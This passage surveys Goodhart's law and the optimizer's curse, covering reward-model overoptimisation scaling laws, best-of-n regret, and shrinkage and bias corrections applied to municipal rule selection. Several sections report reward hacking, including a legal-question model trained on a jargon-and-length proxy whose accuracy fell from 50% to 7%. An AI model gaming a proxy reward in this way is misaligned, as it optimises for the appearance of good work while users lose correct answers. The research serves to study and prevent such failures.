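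*On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) distinguishes a weak form of the law, in which pushing the score higher does not advance the true goal, from a strong form, in which it harms that goal. Which form occurs depends mostly on how common very large errors in the score are, and on whether the worst options have the largest errors.

### When harder selection still helps

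Suppose that true values and errors are independent and normally distributed, with variances *a* and *b*. An option whose score is *m* above the mean then has a true value that is, on average, *a* / (*a* + *b*) × *m* above the mean. If the two variances are equal, the true value is on average half as far above the mean as the score. With standard deviations of 1, the highest-scoring of ten options has an average score 2.18 above the mean and an average true value 1.09 above it. For a thousand options, these figures are 4.58 and 2.29. Searching a thousand options instead of ten therefore roughly doubles both the gain in true value and the amount by which the score overstates it.

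Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law. An independence-free and paradigm-agnostic formalisation*, allow the errors to depend on the true values. If *c* is the covariance between them, the fraction becomes (*a* + *c*) / (*a* + *b* + 2*c*). It doesn't depend on *m*, so under normal distributions a score that is useful across the whole list is equally useful at the top. The fraction can be negative if the errors vary more than the true values and are strongly negatively correlated with them, but such a score would mislead across the whole list. Majka and El-Mhamdi exclude that case by assuming that the true values vary more than the errors.

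The correlation between score and true value weakens among the highest scorers because their scores hardly differ. Majka and El-Mhamdi call this the benign form of Goodhart's law, since the true value still keeps rising. A policy maker who checked the correlation only within a shortlist might discard a score that is still useful for choosing rule sets.

### When large errors take over

Now suppose that true values are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and that a typing error has added 10 to the scores of 1% of the options, regardless of their true value. The top half by score has an average true value of 0.75, and the top 10% averages 0.91. But the average falls back to 0.75 for the top 2%. The top 1% consists entirely of options with typing errors, so it averages 0.50, the same as a random choice.

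This happens more generally with heavy-tailed errors, whose large values become rare more slowly than in any exponential distribution. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves that if errors are independent of true value and have a sufficiently heavier tail, the average true value of the selected options returns to the overall average as the selection threshold rises. If the errors have a light enough tail and true value has no upper limit, the average true value rises without limit. Each estimate is the sum of true value and error, and when such a sum is extremely large, most of it usually comes from the quantity with the heavier tail.

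Exponentially distributed errors are on the border between the two. El-Mhamdi and Hoang show that if true values are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the true value rises to a plateau and stays there however high the selection threshold is. By their formula, errors averaging 0.1 give a plateau of about 0.90.

Independent errors can remove the benefit of selection, but in these cases they never push the average true value of the selected options below that of a random choice. That happens only if the errors are worse for bad options. El-Mhamdi and Hoang construct a case in which the error has zero mean and the same variance at every level of true value, yet the true value of the selected options falls without limit as selection gets stronger. Very large errors are slightly more common among the worst options, so strong enough selection picks those options, and checking only the mean and variance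 of the errors would not reveal the problem.

The table uses Majka and El-Mhamdi's names for the possible outcomes.

| Form | True value as the bar rises | A case in which it occurs |
|---|---|---|
| None | Rises to its maximum, and the score stays informative | Heavy-tailed true values, light-tailed independent errors |
| Benign | Rises to its maximum, while the correlation among top scorers fades | Normal true values and errors |
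| Weak | Stays below some ceiling | Light-tailed true values, heavy-tailed independent errors |
| Strong | Falls to its minimum | Heavy-tailed errors that are largest where true value is lowest |

Papers use different names for the same result. When heavy-tailed independent errors bring the true value back to average, Majka and El-Mhamdi call the result weak, Kwa and colleagues call it catastrophic, and El-Mhamdi and Hoang call it strong because the true value falls on the way there. The tails are also not the only factor. In Majka and El-Mhamdi's example of the strong form, errors with a lighter tail made the true value fall faster.

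El-Mhamdi and Hoang suggest a rough limit on how selective to be when errors have thick tails. If the score and the true value have a correlation of 0.9, choosing fewer than about half of the options may already be counterproductive. At 0.99 the limit is 14%, and choosing the top 1% safely would take a correlation of 0.99995. These figures are probably too pessimistic for many problems. In one of their examples, where true values also had a fairly thick tail, the harm began only around the top one in four million, although their rule would have put the limit near one in 256.

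In their simulation of a content recommender, the measure of user satisfaction underestimated how habit-forming the content was. Although measured and true satisfaction had a correlation of 0.8 across 100,000 settings of the recommender, the setting with the highest measured satisfaction had a true satisfaction of only 986, compared with 56,539 for the best setting.

### Scaling laws for reward models

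Most of the experimental evidence comes from reward models, which developers can use in two ways. In best-of-*n* selection, a language model writes *n* responses and the developer keeps the one with the highest predicted reward. In reinforcement learning, the developer trains the language model to produce responses with high predicted rewards.

It is expensive to have people judge the result at every stage, so Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, replaced them with a fixed "gold" reward model. The gold model labelled the training data, smaller proxy models learned from those labels, and the researchers optimised against the proxies while tracking the gold score. They measured the strength of optimisation by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when the optimised system gives the same distribution of responses as the original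 model and grows as the two move apart. With *d* as the square root of the KL divergence, the gold score followed two formulas:

- best-of-*n* selection: *R*(*d*) = *d* × (α − β*d*)
- reinforcement learning: *R*(*d*) = *d* × (α − β log *d*)

The constants α and β differ between the two methods and depend on the size of the proxy and the amount of training data. In both formulas, α determines the early gain and β the later loss. The best-of-*n* curve peaks at *d* = α / 2β, and the reinforcement learning curve at *d* = e^(α/β − 1). Best-of-*n* selection has a KL divergence of log *n* − (*n* − 1)/*n*, so increasing the number of responses from 10 to 1,000 roughly doubles *d*, from about 1.2 to 2.4.

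Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) found in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* that the second formula also fits methods that train a language model directly on preferences, with no separate reward model. The formula's typical error was half that of a quadratic curve.

Gao and colleagues varied the amount of preference data, but they found no clean law for its effect. In September 2026, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, proposed one. They prove, for normally distributed true rewards, that the average gain over the original model is at most

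σ × √(2 × min{*K*, log(1 + 2*pM*)}).

Here σ is the standard deviation of the true reward, *K* is the KL divergence, *M* is the number of comparisons in the training data, and *p* is the share of all possible responses that suit a given prompt. The first limit applies because a system that stays close to the original model can't make the rare excellent responses much more likely. The second applies because *M* comparisons involve at most 2*M* responses, and the data can't be used to identify the good ones among the rest.

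To test the law, they used a gold model with 70 billion parameters and proxies with 0.6 to 4 billion, trained on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. For each proxy they found the *n*, up to 8,192, at which the gold reward peaked. With the smallest proxy, a straight line in √log *M* explained 99.2% of the variation in those peaks, compared with 80.3% for √*M* and 57.1% for *M*. A line in log *M* explained 99.0%, too close to the result for √log *M* to tell which fits better. With the larger proxies, √log *M* fitted better than log *M* when the labels were free of noise. When noise reversed about a third of the labels, all the fits were somewhat looser, and log *M* did slightly better in two of the four tests.

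The revision changes the practical advice more than the shape of the curve. Developers need to consider how much data they have when they set the strength of optimisation, because *K* should grow only about as fast as log *M*. More data also helps modestly, since going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 raises √log *M* by just 40%, and doubling the data from there would add less than 3%.

The theorem explains why the gain stops, but not why it reverses. In the construction that comes close to the limit, the proxy scores each response at its expected true reward given the data. Optimising harder against such a proxy can never lower the average true reward. So when optimising against a real proxy lowers the gold score, the proxy must be scoring some responses higher than its data justify. The policy maker's raw estimates have the same fault, because they do not discount a rule's lucky errors.

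Both experiments measured how well small models imitate a large one, so the constants may not hold for human judgement. Direct evidence about the tails is also scarce. Kwa and colleagues examined two open reward models and found scores mostly consistent with light tails, which suggests that the errors are light-tailed too. But they doubt that real errors are independent of true value, and if they aren't, stronger optimisation can lower the true value even when the errors are light-tailed.

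### Best-of-*n* selection under an imperfect reward

Best-of-*n* selection is the closest parallel to choosing rules with a solver, since both score a set of finished candidates and keep the highest scorer. Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, worked out how far it can fall short. Let ε be the reward model's typical error (the root mean square) on the language model's ordinary responses, with rewards between 0 and 1. Up to a constant factor, the regret is at most

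*C* × log(1/ε) / *n* + ε√*n*.

*C* is large when the language model seldom produces the kind of response an ideal chooser would pick. The first term shrinks as *n* grows, because a larger sample is more likely to include an excellent response. The second term grows because best-of-*n* selection can make a given response up to *n* times as likely as before. If the reward model's large errors are on responses whose probability rises this much, the average squared error can rise from ε² to as much as *n*ε², and the typical error from ε to ε√*n*. If ε is 0.01, the typical error can reach 0.1 for the best of 100 responses and 1, the whole scale, for the best of 10,000.

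Huang and colleagues also proved that these losses can occur. For some problems, even the best choice of *n* leaves a regret of about ε^(2/3), while the best possible method reduces it to about ε. At an ε of 0.001, that is roughly 0.01 compared with 0.001, ignoring constants. The gap disappears if the ideal chooser never makes any response more than a modest factor likelier than the language model does. These are worst cases, but in practice too, accuracy on school mathematics problems rose with *n* at first and then fell, while the predicted reward kept rising.

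The true reward can rise again after it falls. In *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2025) list four paths it can take as *n* grows: it can rise, fall, rise and then fall, or fall and then rise. They state a theorem that rules out anything more complicated, but it needs an extra condition. It holds if the average true reward changes direction at most once as the score increases, and can fail otherwise. For example, suppose the true reward is 1 for responses that score between the 50th and 90th percentiles or in the top 1%, and 0 for all others. The average true reward is then 0.41 for a single response, 0.63 for the best of 3, 0.29 for the best of 25, and 0.63 again for the best of 100. A developer who finds a peak therefore can't be sure that it is the highest one without knowing that the condition holds.

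*Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment* (Sriraman and Block, March 2026) defends the method. Adam Block co-wrote both papers. The reply replaces average reward with the win rate, the chance that the chosen response beats an ordinary one from the same language model. It also judges the reward model by how often it gets such comparisons wrong, which is closer to how developers train it. By these standards, best-of-*n* selection with a well-chosen *n* is as good as any method could be, up to a logarithmic factor, but it still overoptimises if *n* is too large.

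The two results are compatible because they measure losses differently. Huang and colleagues' bad cases involve rare responses with a large difference in reward, and these barely affect a win rate. If a method gives a disastrous response 1% of the time, its win rate falls by at most one percentage point, but its average reward can fall a lot.

Average value seems the better standard for rule sets, as long as the sizes of the values are meaningful. A council wants to know how much harm a bad rule would do, and a win rate shows only how often a rule set beats the alternatives. But if people's judgements are reliable only as rankings, as Serramia Amoros suspects in a thesis, there may be no meaningful amount to average. The win rate is then the better measure, and the defence of best-of-*n* applies.

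### A lawyer that stops answering

In the scaling-law experiments, the proxy is meant to predict the true reward. In *Better Call Reward*, Sahoo and Shenk (2026) instead trained a language model with eight billion parameters on 16 kinds of yes-or-no legal question, and rewarded it for citations, legal jargon and length, regardless of its answer. The true reward was 1 for a right answer, −1 for a wrong one and 0 for none. Over the training run, the proxy reward rose from −0.5 to 1.7, while the true reward stayed close to zero.

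| Result on 320 test questions | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers | 160 | 23 |
| Wrong answers | 128 | 12 |
| No usable answer | 32 | 285 |
| Average true reward | 0.10 | 0.03 |

Accuracy fell from 50% to 7%, almost entirely because the model stopped giving answers. Sahoo and Shenk traced this to response length. The reward kept increasing with length past 256 tokens (word pieces), the most the model could write, so responses grew until they hit that limit and lost the final line, where the answer belonged. They can't yet tell whether the model had also learned to avoid committing to an answer. A test with a higher limit would help separate the two explanations.

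The example also shows that how harmful training looks depends on how true value is measured. Training sharply reduced accuracy but lowered the true reward by only 0.07, because losing 137 right answers reduced the reward only slightly more than losing 116 wrong ones raised it. A client who needs an answer would probably prefer to measure accuracy, but one who would act on a wrong answer might prefer the true reward.

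Sahoo and Shenk built the proxy to fail, so the experiment can't show how often real proxies do, but it does show that even a noise-free reward can misdirect the search. Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, argue that every reward compresses a complicated goal into a few measurable features, so that very different responses get the same score. Optimisation then favours whichever of those responses is easiest to produce. A value score that records only civility and timeliness has the same weakness, because two rules with equal scores may treat people who can't bend down to pick up litter very differently.

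### Does this carry over to rule sets?

An exact optimiser does best-of-*n* selection with every allowed rule set as a candidate. With 500 rules and no conflicts, choosing one set with certainty has a KL divergence of about 347 from choosing a set at random, compared with about 8 for the best of 8,192 responses. If the reward-model curves applied directly, the optimiser would be far past any measured peak.

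They don't apply directly, because the sets share their errors. Suppose all 500 rules are worthless and each score has independent noise σ. A typical set contains 250 rules, so the noise in its total is about 16σ. If every set had its own independent error of this size, the highest total would be roughly 416σ too high. The actual figure is 200σ on average, because all the sets are built from the same 500 errors. Huang and colleagues' bound is no use here for a similar reason. It allows for nearly all the error being in the winning candidate, which can't happen when the totals are sums over rules.

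The errors are also bounded. Every judgement lies between −1 and 1, so under the linear promotion function a rule's score can be off by at most twice the sum of the weights. Kwa and colleagues point out that values over a finite set can't be heavy-tailed in the technical sense, though they can behave as if they were. The typing errors behaved this way with an error of only 10.

A few badly misread rules in a short list are enough to produce the strong form. Suppose a city has a hundred candidate rules. It has measured 95 of them perfectly, and their true values are normally distributed around zero with a standard deviation of 0.3. The other five are harmful rules worth −1 each, but a badly worded question gives them scores of 1. Score and true value still have a correlation of 0.29 across the whole list. The next table shows what happens as the budget shrinks and the solver has to be more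 selective.

| Rules the budget allows | Average score per chosen rule | Average true value per chosen rule |
|---|---|---|
| 100 (the whole list) | 0.05 | −0.05 |
| 40 | 0.39 | 0.14 |
| 20 | 0.59 | 0.09 |
| 10 | 0.80 | −0.20 |
| 5 | 1.00 | −0.98 |

Selection helps when the city has a budget for 40 rules, because the good rules outweigh the five bad ones. If the budget covers only five, almost all the rules the city enacts are bad ones whose value was overestimated, even though the average estimated value per rule is the highest so far.

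Even independent, normally distributed noise can cause overoptimisation when the choice is a set of rules. In the simulation by Gupta and colleagues, where most of the hundred options were harmful, skipping the options with the smallest positive estimates gave a set with a true value of 7.5, while the exact solver's set had a true value of 3.0. If only five of the hundred had been good, the exact solver would have chosen a set with an estimated value of 9.4 and a true value of −6.0, worse than enacting nothing.

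This does not contradict the result that normal errors are benign, because that result assumes the errors have the same spread for good and bad candidates. Single rules can meet this assumption even when sets of rules don't. When most rules are harmful, larger sets are worse on average, and their errors are also more spread out because they add up more estimates. The worst sets therefore have the widest errors, as in El-Mhamdi and Hoang's most damaging case, though here the length of the list limits the harm.

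Whether this counts as a failure of optimisation depends on the comparison. The exact solver's set, worth 3.0, is far better than a random set from Gupta and colleagues' list, which is worth −36 on average if a coin toss decides each option. But a cautious selection is worth 7.5, and in the worse example even doing nothing is better than using the solver's set. Reward-model experiments start from a language model that already writes decent responses. Similarly, the fair comparison for a city is probably the rules it has now.

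Choosing from a fixed list of rules largely avoids one cause of overoptimisation in language models. Training moves a language model towards responses unlike those its reward model learned from, and Wang and colleagues add that models and their evaluators can adapt to each other's blind spots. A solver can't write new rules or reword old ones, so every error it exploits was there before it started. A hundred rules and two values involve only 400 judgements, and a city could recheck the ones behind the winning set before enacting it, whereas nobody can recheck the judgements for every response a language model might write.

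That protection weakens once people or programs write proposals to score well. A lobbyist who knows that the survey asks about civility can describe almost any restriction as civil, and a language model could produce thousands of such descriptions overnight. The list then increasingly contains proposals that the survey overrates, much as a model trained against a reward model increasingly produces outputs that the reward model overrates.

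### An experiment that would tell

Maier, Maier and David (2025) argue in *Take Goodhart Seriously* that nobody can tell in advance where optimisation turns harmful, because nobody can write down the true goal. They conclude that developers of general-purpose AI need a firm limit on optimisation. For a rule list, their premise holds only under some definitions of true value. The city can't measure what people would think after full reflection, but if the target is the population's average judgement, it can measure that quite well by asking enough people.

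In that case, the study could copy the gold-model design. Several thousand residents would score a hundred real proposals, and their average scores would be the reference. Small panels of about nine people would then score the same proposals, and a solver would choose rules using one panel's scores at a time. The researchers would vary the strength of the search, from the best of ten random allowed sets to the best of a thousand and then the exact optimum. They would also add rules one by one in order of score, and repeat everything under tighter budgets. At each step, they would compare the panel's total for the chosen set with the reference total.

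If the reference total keeps rising up to the exact optimum, the city loses nothing by running the solver to the end. If the total peaks earlier, the city could investigate why by increasing the panels from nine people to nine hundred. If the peak moves towards the exact optimum as the panels grow, it comes from noise. If it doesn't move, that suggests a problem that adding people doesn't correct, such as drawing the panel from the wrong part of the population.

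However, a reference based on the same questionnaire would share its mistakes. To detect them, the researchers would need a second reference based on questions about the rule itself, such as whether same-sex couples should be allowed to adopt, rather than how good they are as parents. They could also shuffle the measured errors among the rules at random and run the solver again. If the shuffled errors do less damage than the real ones, the real errors are concentrated on bad rules, and the city has reason to fear the strong form of Goodhart's law.

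## Correcting the estimates before and after the choice

Even without a reference survey, a city can correct for the noise it knows about. Smith and Winkler recommended correcting the scores before running the solver, which can change the rules the city chooses. Correcting them afterwards changes only the value it promises from those rules.

### Shrinking noisy scores

Suppose that the true scores of rules like those on the list are normally distributed with mean *m* and variance τ². This distribution is the prior. If a rule's estimate *V* has normally distributed noise with variance σ², the average true score of rules with that estimate is

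posterior mean = *m* + τ² / (τ² + σ²) × (*V* − *m*).

The fraction is the share of the estimate's distance from the prior mean that remains after the correction. It is close to 1 for a precise estimate and close to 0 for a very noisy one.

Suppose the prior has a mean of 0 and a variance of 0.1. A ban on feeding pigeons has an estimated score of 0.5, but few people judged it, so its noise variance is 0.3. A ban on night-time drilling has an estimated score of 0.4 from a larger survey, with a noise variance of 0.05. The correction multiplies the pigeon ban's score by 0.1/0.4, or a quarter, which gives 0.125. It multiplies the drilling ban's score by 0.1/0.15, or two thirds, which gives about 0.27. If the city has room for only one ban, it should now pick the drilling ban.

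If both estimates had a noise variance of 0.3, they would shrink to 0.125 and 0.10, and the pigeon ban would still rank higher. With equal noise and a common prior, every estimate shrinks by the same factor, so the order never changes. If the rules have no conflicts or costs and the prior mean is zero, even unequal noise doesn't change which rules the solver chooses, because positive scores stay positive after shrinkage. Only the predicted total falls.

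### Why posterior means don't disappoint on average

The posterior mean is the average true score given the survey's estimates. The city's choice depends only on those estimates, so the posterior mean is still right on average for whichever rule the city picks. A raw estimate is right on average only for a given true score, which the city never learns. A reader's comment on the blog post *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It* quotes Smith and Winkler's name for this point, "proper conditioning".

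Posterior means can also be added together, so the city can use them as the coefficients in the integer programme. The solver will then return the rule set with the highest expected true value, and the predicted total will be right on average. In *Breaking the Winner's Curse with Bayesian Hybrid Shrinkage* (Mudd, Zaidi and colleagues, 2026), researchers at Meta use the same kind of sum to estimate the combined effect of many product changes.

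The guarantee holds on average across all the rules that the prior describes, but it may not hold for a particular pair. For the winner of the two litter duties, the estimate averaged 0.37 and the true value averaged 0.22. With a prior variance of 0.1, equal to the noise variance in that example, shrinkage halves the average estimate to 0.18. The city would then do slightly better than it promised, because these two duties are better on average than the prior assumes.

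Some statisticians have argued since the 1990s that a Bayesian needs no adjustment for selection, because the posterior already accounts for all the data. Mudd and colleagues agree for the case where a company tests many different changes once each and launches the ones that pass. But if the company tests the same change several times and counts only the successful tests, the posterior needs an adjustment too. A city would make this mistake if it surveyed residents about the litter duty five times and used only the favourable results.

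### Learning the prior from the list

With a long list of candidates, the prior can be estimated from the candidates' own estimates. These vary partly because the rules differ in true value and partly because of noise, so subtracting the average noise variance from their total variance gives an estimate of the prior variance, τ². Statisticians call this approach empirical Bayes. A hierarchical model treats the prior's mean and variance as further unknowns and estimates them together with the rules' values in one step.

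A puzzle in the comments under *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It* describes ten boxes of gold coins. Each label shows the number of coins inside, plus one roll of that box's die, minus a second roll. One box has a one-sided die, so its label of 50 is exact. The other nine have 20-sided dice and labels of 53, 52, 37, 60, 44, 36, 56, 45 and 54. The box labelled 60 looks best, but it and the other eight boxes with 20-sided dice each hold 45 coins.

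The labels alone are enough to avoid the mistake. The nine noisy labels have a mean of 48.6 and a variance of 71.5, and the dice account for 66.5 of that variance. This leaves about 5 for real differences between the boxes, so each label should keep only 7% of its distance from the mean. The label of 60 shrinks to 49.4, just below the exact 50.

In *Shrink Responsibly*, Hull and Kolesár (2026) apply empirical Bayes to schools in Charlotte-Mecklenburg, North Carolina. They estimate how much each school and grade raises pupils' test scores, in standard deviations of those scores. The elementary-school estimates have a standard deviation of 0.121 and an average standard error of 0.052. For middle schools, the figures are 0.153 and 0.035. By the subtraction above, a typical elementary estimate should keep about 82% of its distance from the mean and a typical middle-school estimate about 95%,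 so most of the variation in the estimates reflects real differences. If a city's rule scores were this precise, shrinkage would change them little.

In *SAGE* (2026), a method for improving the prompts given to language models, the prior fitted across the candidate prompts had a mean gain of 1.02% and a standard deviation of 1.88%. The noise had a larger standard deviation than these real differences between prompts, so a measured gain of 5% would shrink to about 3% or less.

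*SAGE* also points to a formula that needs no explicit prior, known as Tweedie's formula:

posterior mean = *V* + σ² × (slope of log *f* at *V*).

Here *f* is the distribution of the estimates, which the city can see. Higher estimates are rarer at the top of the range, so the slope is negative there and the formula lowers those estimates. The noise must still be normal with a known variance, and measuring the slope among the highest estimates takes many candidates.

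### When the prior has the wrong shape

The values of real rules may not be normally distributed, but shrinkage can still help. In the simulation by Gupta and colleagues, 14 options were worth 1 and 86 were worth −1, which is far from a normal distribution. These values have a mean of −0.72 and a variance of 0.48, and the noise variance is 0.67. A normal prior with the same mean and variance as the true values gives a positive posterior mean only to options with estimates above 1.0. The table compares the average results of choosing those options with the results of two alternatives, assuming normal noise as in the earlier calculations.

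| Prior | Options chosen | Promised total | True total |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (raw estimates) | Estimates above 0 | 18.4 | 3.0 |
| Normal, with the right mean and variance | Estimates above 1.0 | 2.0 | 6.4 |
| The actual mix of 14 good and 86 bad options | Estimates above 0.6 | 7.5 | 7.5 |

Using the normal prior more than doubles the true total of the chosen set, but the predicted total is now much too low. The prediction is accurate only when the prior is the actual mix. The prior's mean matters most here, since a normal prior centred on zero would not have changed the choice.

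Using one prior for the whole list can also shrink the estimate for an exceptional rule too much. Mudd and colleagues therefore adjust the prior variance for each estimate, so that the estimates furthest from zero barely shrink. If the prior variance and the noise variance are both 0.1, ordinary shrinkage reduces an estimate of 1 to 0.50, whereas their formula reduces it to 0.73. Their formula shrinks small estimates more, reducing 0.3 to 0.10 instead of 0.15.

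This formula suits a list with a few outstanding rules and errors that are rarely extreme. It would do harm in the earlier example where a badly worded question gave five harmful rules scores of 1, because it would shrink those scores less than ordinary shrinkage does. An extreme score can come from an exceptional rule or an exceptional error, and the formula adjusts both in the same way.

### Shrinking judgements or rule scores

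A city can shrink either the finished rule scores or the judgements that go into them. Both methods give the same result if all the judgements are equally noisy and their true values have the same variance and a prior mean of zero. Otherwise, the methods can lead to different choices.

Using one prior for all scores ignores the value weights. Suppose that half the duties affect a value with weight 1 and the other half a value with weight 8, and that half of the variance in the estimates of how much each duty promotes its value is noise. Every score should then be halved. But both the true variance and the noise variance are 64 times as large for scores on the heavier value. A common prior with the average variance would keep 97% of a score on the lighter value and only 34% of a score on the heavier one, which would put the policy maker's more important value at a disadvantage.

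Hull and Kolesár warn that the simplest version of empirical Bayes assumes true values are unrelated to the precision of their estimates. This assumption fails if better schools attract more pupils, because their estimates are then more precise. Rules may violate it even without weights, since people probably study promising proposals more carefully.

Shrinking each score separately can also make two opposite rules both look beneficial, though by definition one score is the negative of the other. In the Czech Republic, permitting adoption by same-sex couples scored 0.07 and prohibiting it scored −0.07. If both scores shrink halfway towards a common prior mean of 0.1, they become 0.085 and 0.015. Shrinking the judgement on adoption first, then calculating both scores from it, avoids this contradiction.

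Shrinking judgements has an odd effect of its own, because it can raise a rule's score. The narrower litter duty scored 0.3 (0.8 for civility minus 0.5 for timeliness), and the wider one scored 0 (1 minus 1). Suppose the judgements on civility are precise enough to keep 90% of their size, while those on timeliness are so noisy that they keep only 30%. With a prior mean of zero, the scores become

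- litter in the way: 0.9 × 0.8 − 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.57
- all litter in sight: 0.9 × 1 − 0.3 × 1 = 0.60

The wider duty now wins. In effect, shrinkage has cut the weight on timeliness because the city measured it badly. But cleaning up litter obviously takes time, so the prior mean for timeliness should be negative for duties like these. A mean of zero would be right if a duty were as likely to save time as to take it. A policy maker who shrinks judgements has to think about a prior for each value and type of action. This is more work, but the assumptions at least concern things people know something about.

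The second promotion function multiplies judgements together, and the average of a product generally differs from the product of the averages. The city should therefore average the function over the whole posterior distribution instead of putting shrunken judgements into it.

### Where does the prior come from?

Ben-Haim describes the Bayesian remedy but objects that it is unclear where the probability distributions for the true values and the noise would come from. His own alternative, info-gap satisficing, needs no probabilities. Readers of *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It* raised a similar worry. One pointed out that the corrected figures still rest on prior estimates, so the correction might just hide old mistakes.

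One reply is that using the raw scores doesn't avoid choosing a prior. It gives the same answer as a prior with unlimited variance, under which a true score of 1,000 is as plausible as one of 0.1. With weights of 2 and 1, no rule can score above 3 or below −3, so that prior is certainly wrong.

Hull and Kolesár offer a stronger reply. The prior can be the distribution of the fixed true values on this list, rather than a description of an imaginary population from which the rules were drawn. Shrinkage then improves decisions across the list as a whole, even when the normal model is only an approximation. It can still make individual scores less accurate, because it tends to score a truly outstanding rule too low.

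The city can also check how much the prior matters. In the example of the pigeon and drilling bans, the drilling ban stays ahead for any prior variance below 0.95 if the prior mean is zero. If the variance is 0.1, it stays ahead for any prior mean below 0.34. Two officials could therefore disagree considerably about the prior and still choose the same rule, though they would promise different values for it. If a rule's score keeps a quarter of the distance between its estimate and the prior mean, three quarters of any error in the prior mean carries over into the score.

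So the objection is strongest for short lists. The three litter rules are too few to learn a prior from, and a city with no similar rules to compare them with would have to guess the prior. Even a long list won't help detect an error that affects every rule. If a badly worded question raises all the estimates by 0.1, it also raises the learned prior mean by 0.1, and the shrunken scores are still 0.1 too high.

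### Asking again about the chosen rules

If a city is content with its choice and only wants a realistic forecast, the simplest way to get one is to have new people judge the chosen rules. Their errors had no influence on the choice, so if the question is sound, their estimates will be right on average, whichever rules were chosen. If the solver selects fifty of a hundred worthless rules, their estimated total will be about 40σ. A new panel with the same noise would estimate the total at zero on average, typically within about 7σ.

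The city must then report the new total for the whole set. If it drops the rules that scored badly in the second round and adds up the new scores of the rest, selection will bias the total again. About 25 of the fifty worthless rules would remain, and their new scores would add up to about 20σ. Dropping the low-scoring rules may be sensible, but the city would then need to have a third panel score the remaining rules, or shrink their scores.

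Splitting the original panel avoids recruiting new people but makes both the choice and the forecast less reliable. In the example with the two litter duties, nine people judged both. If six of them make the choice and the other three evaluate it, the average disappointment is zero. But the chance of picking the wrong duty rises from 25% to 29%, and the average regret rises from 0.075 to 0.088. The three evaluators' forecast is also typically off by 0.55, nearly twice the difference between the duties' true values.

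Cross-fitting wastes less data. The city chooses with one half of the judgements, evaluates with the other, then swaps the halves and averages the two results. If the two halves lead to different rules, the average doesn't describe either of them. In simulations by Berman and colleagues, cross-fitting was best at removing bias from the winner's estimate when the options were equal or only slightly different, but the raw estimate was best when they differed by 0.8 standard deviations of individual responses.

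Another approach is to simulate the selection. In a parametric bootstrap, the city treats its estimates as the true scores, then repeatedly adds fresh noise and reruns the solver. It subtracts the average disappointment in these simulations from its promise. Gelman writes in *The optimizer’s curse* that he and his co-authors studied this method and a hierarchical model in 2007. The bootstrap tends to correct too little when options are close, because noisy estimates lie further apart than the true values. For a hundred worthless rules, it would subtract about 28σ of the 40σ on average, leaving 12σ of disappointment.

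### Confidence intervals for a winner

A council may want a range as well as a single forecast. An ordinary 95% confidence interval, which extends 1.96σ on either side of the estimate, contains the true value less than 95% of the time if the option was chosen because of its estimate. In *Inference on Winners*, Andrews, Kitagawa and McCloskey (2024) construct intervals that contain the true value in 95% of the cases in which that particular option wins. They also derive an estimate that is equally likely to be too high or too low in those cases.

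This standard is demanding, and the intervals can become very wide when several options are close. *A Flexible Defense Against the Winner's Curse* (Zrnic and Fithian, 2024) cites a proof that one common version has infinite length on average. Andrews and colleagues therefore also offer a hybrid interval, which only has to be right on average over the options that might have won. It is shorter but still assumes normally distributed errors whose variances and correlations are known or can be estimated.

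Zrnic and Fithian's zoom correction needs only a limit on how likely large errors are, so it works even if nobody knows how the errors are correlated. It tests every possible list of true scores and keeps those under which the observed estimates would not be surprising. The interval runs from the winner's lowest true score on any of those lists to its highest. The test allows wide margins for options far behind the leader, so these options account for hardly any of the 5% chance of error.

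The interval therefore depends on how close the other estimates are to the winner's. If the winner is far ahead, the interval is the ordinary ±1.96σ. If ten options with independent normal errors are practically tied, it can extend up to 2.80σ from the estimate, and with a hundred options, up to 3.47σ. It usually extends further below the estimate than above it, which is consistent with the upward bias in the winner's estimate.

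Similarly, no set's total can be overestimated by more than the sum of all the positive errors on the list. For a hundred rules with independent normal noise σ, that sum stays below about 50σ in 95% of surveys. The city can therefore subtract 50σ from its estimated total and be confident that the set is worth at least the remainder, whichever set the solver picks. This limit is very cautious. If all hundred rules were clearly worth having, there would be no real selection, and subtracting about 16σ would be enough.

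Observational data add another difficulty because researchers have to adjust for many background characteristics. Wei, Zhou and colleagues (2022), in *Inference on the Best Policies with Many Covariates*, propose a resampling method for this case. It relies on large samples and a reliable estimate of how the policies' errors are correlated. In a fundraising experiment, the second-best policy asked donors for 25% more than their highest past gift. The correction lowered its estimate only slightly, but the evidence was no longer strong enough to conclude that the policy worked.

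### A formula for the bias

Rerunning a large optimisation hundreds of times can be slow. Iyengar, Lam and Wang (2023), in *Optimizer's Information Criterion*, calculate the bias from a single run. They write the problem as minimising a cost, so the bias makes a decision look too cheap. For each observation in a sample of *n*, they multiply how much that observation moved the decision by how much such a move changes the cost measured on it. The corrected figure is

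corrected cost = sample cost − (1/*n*) × average of these products.

The products are mostly negative, because each observation pulls the decision towards whatever suits that observation, so the correction raises the cost.

For example, a city asks ten residents when a park should close. The cost for each person is the squared gap between the closing time and the time that person wants, and the times residents want have a variance of 1. The best closing time for the sample is the average of the ten answers. The measured cost is 0.90 on average, while the true average cost for all residents is 1.10. The formula raises the measured figure to 1.08.

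In a test with 40 investments and 100 observations, Iyengar and colleagues used the formula to choose how cautious a portfolio should be and found the setting that was truly best. The raw average overstated the portfolios' performance, while five-fold cross-validation, which uses four fifths of the data to choose a portfolio and the rest to test it, understated it.

The formula assumes that the decision responds smoothly to the data and that the cost curves upwards around the best decision, so it doesn't apply directly to the value score. The value score is a linear sum of yes-or-no choices, and a small change in one judgement usually leaves the chosen set unchanged but occasionally swaps a whole rule. Iyengar and colleagues say that linear problems need smoothing first. The bias also shrinks faster in their smooth problems, where four times as much data cuts it to about a quarter. For worthless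 rules, the disappointment is proportional to σ, so four times as many judges only halve it.

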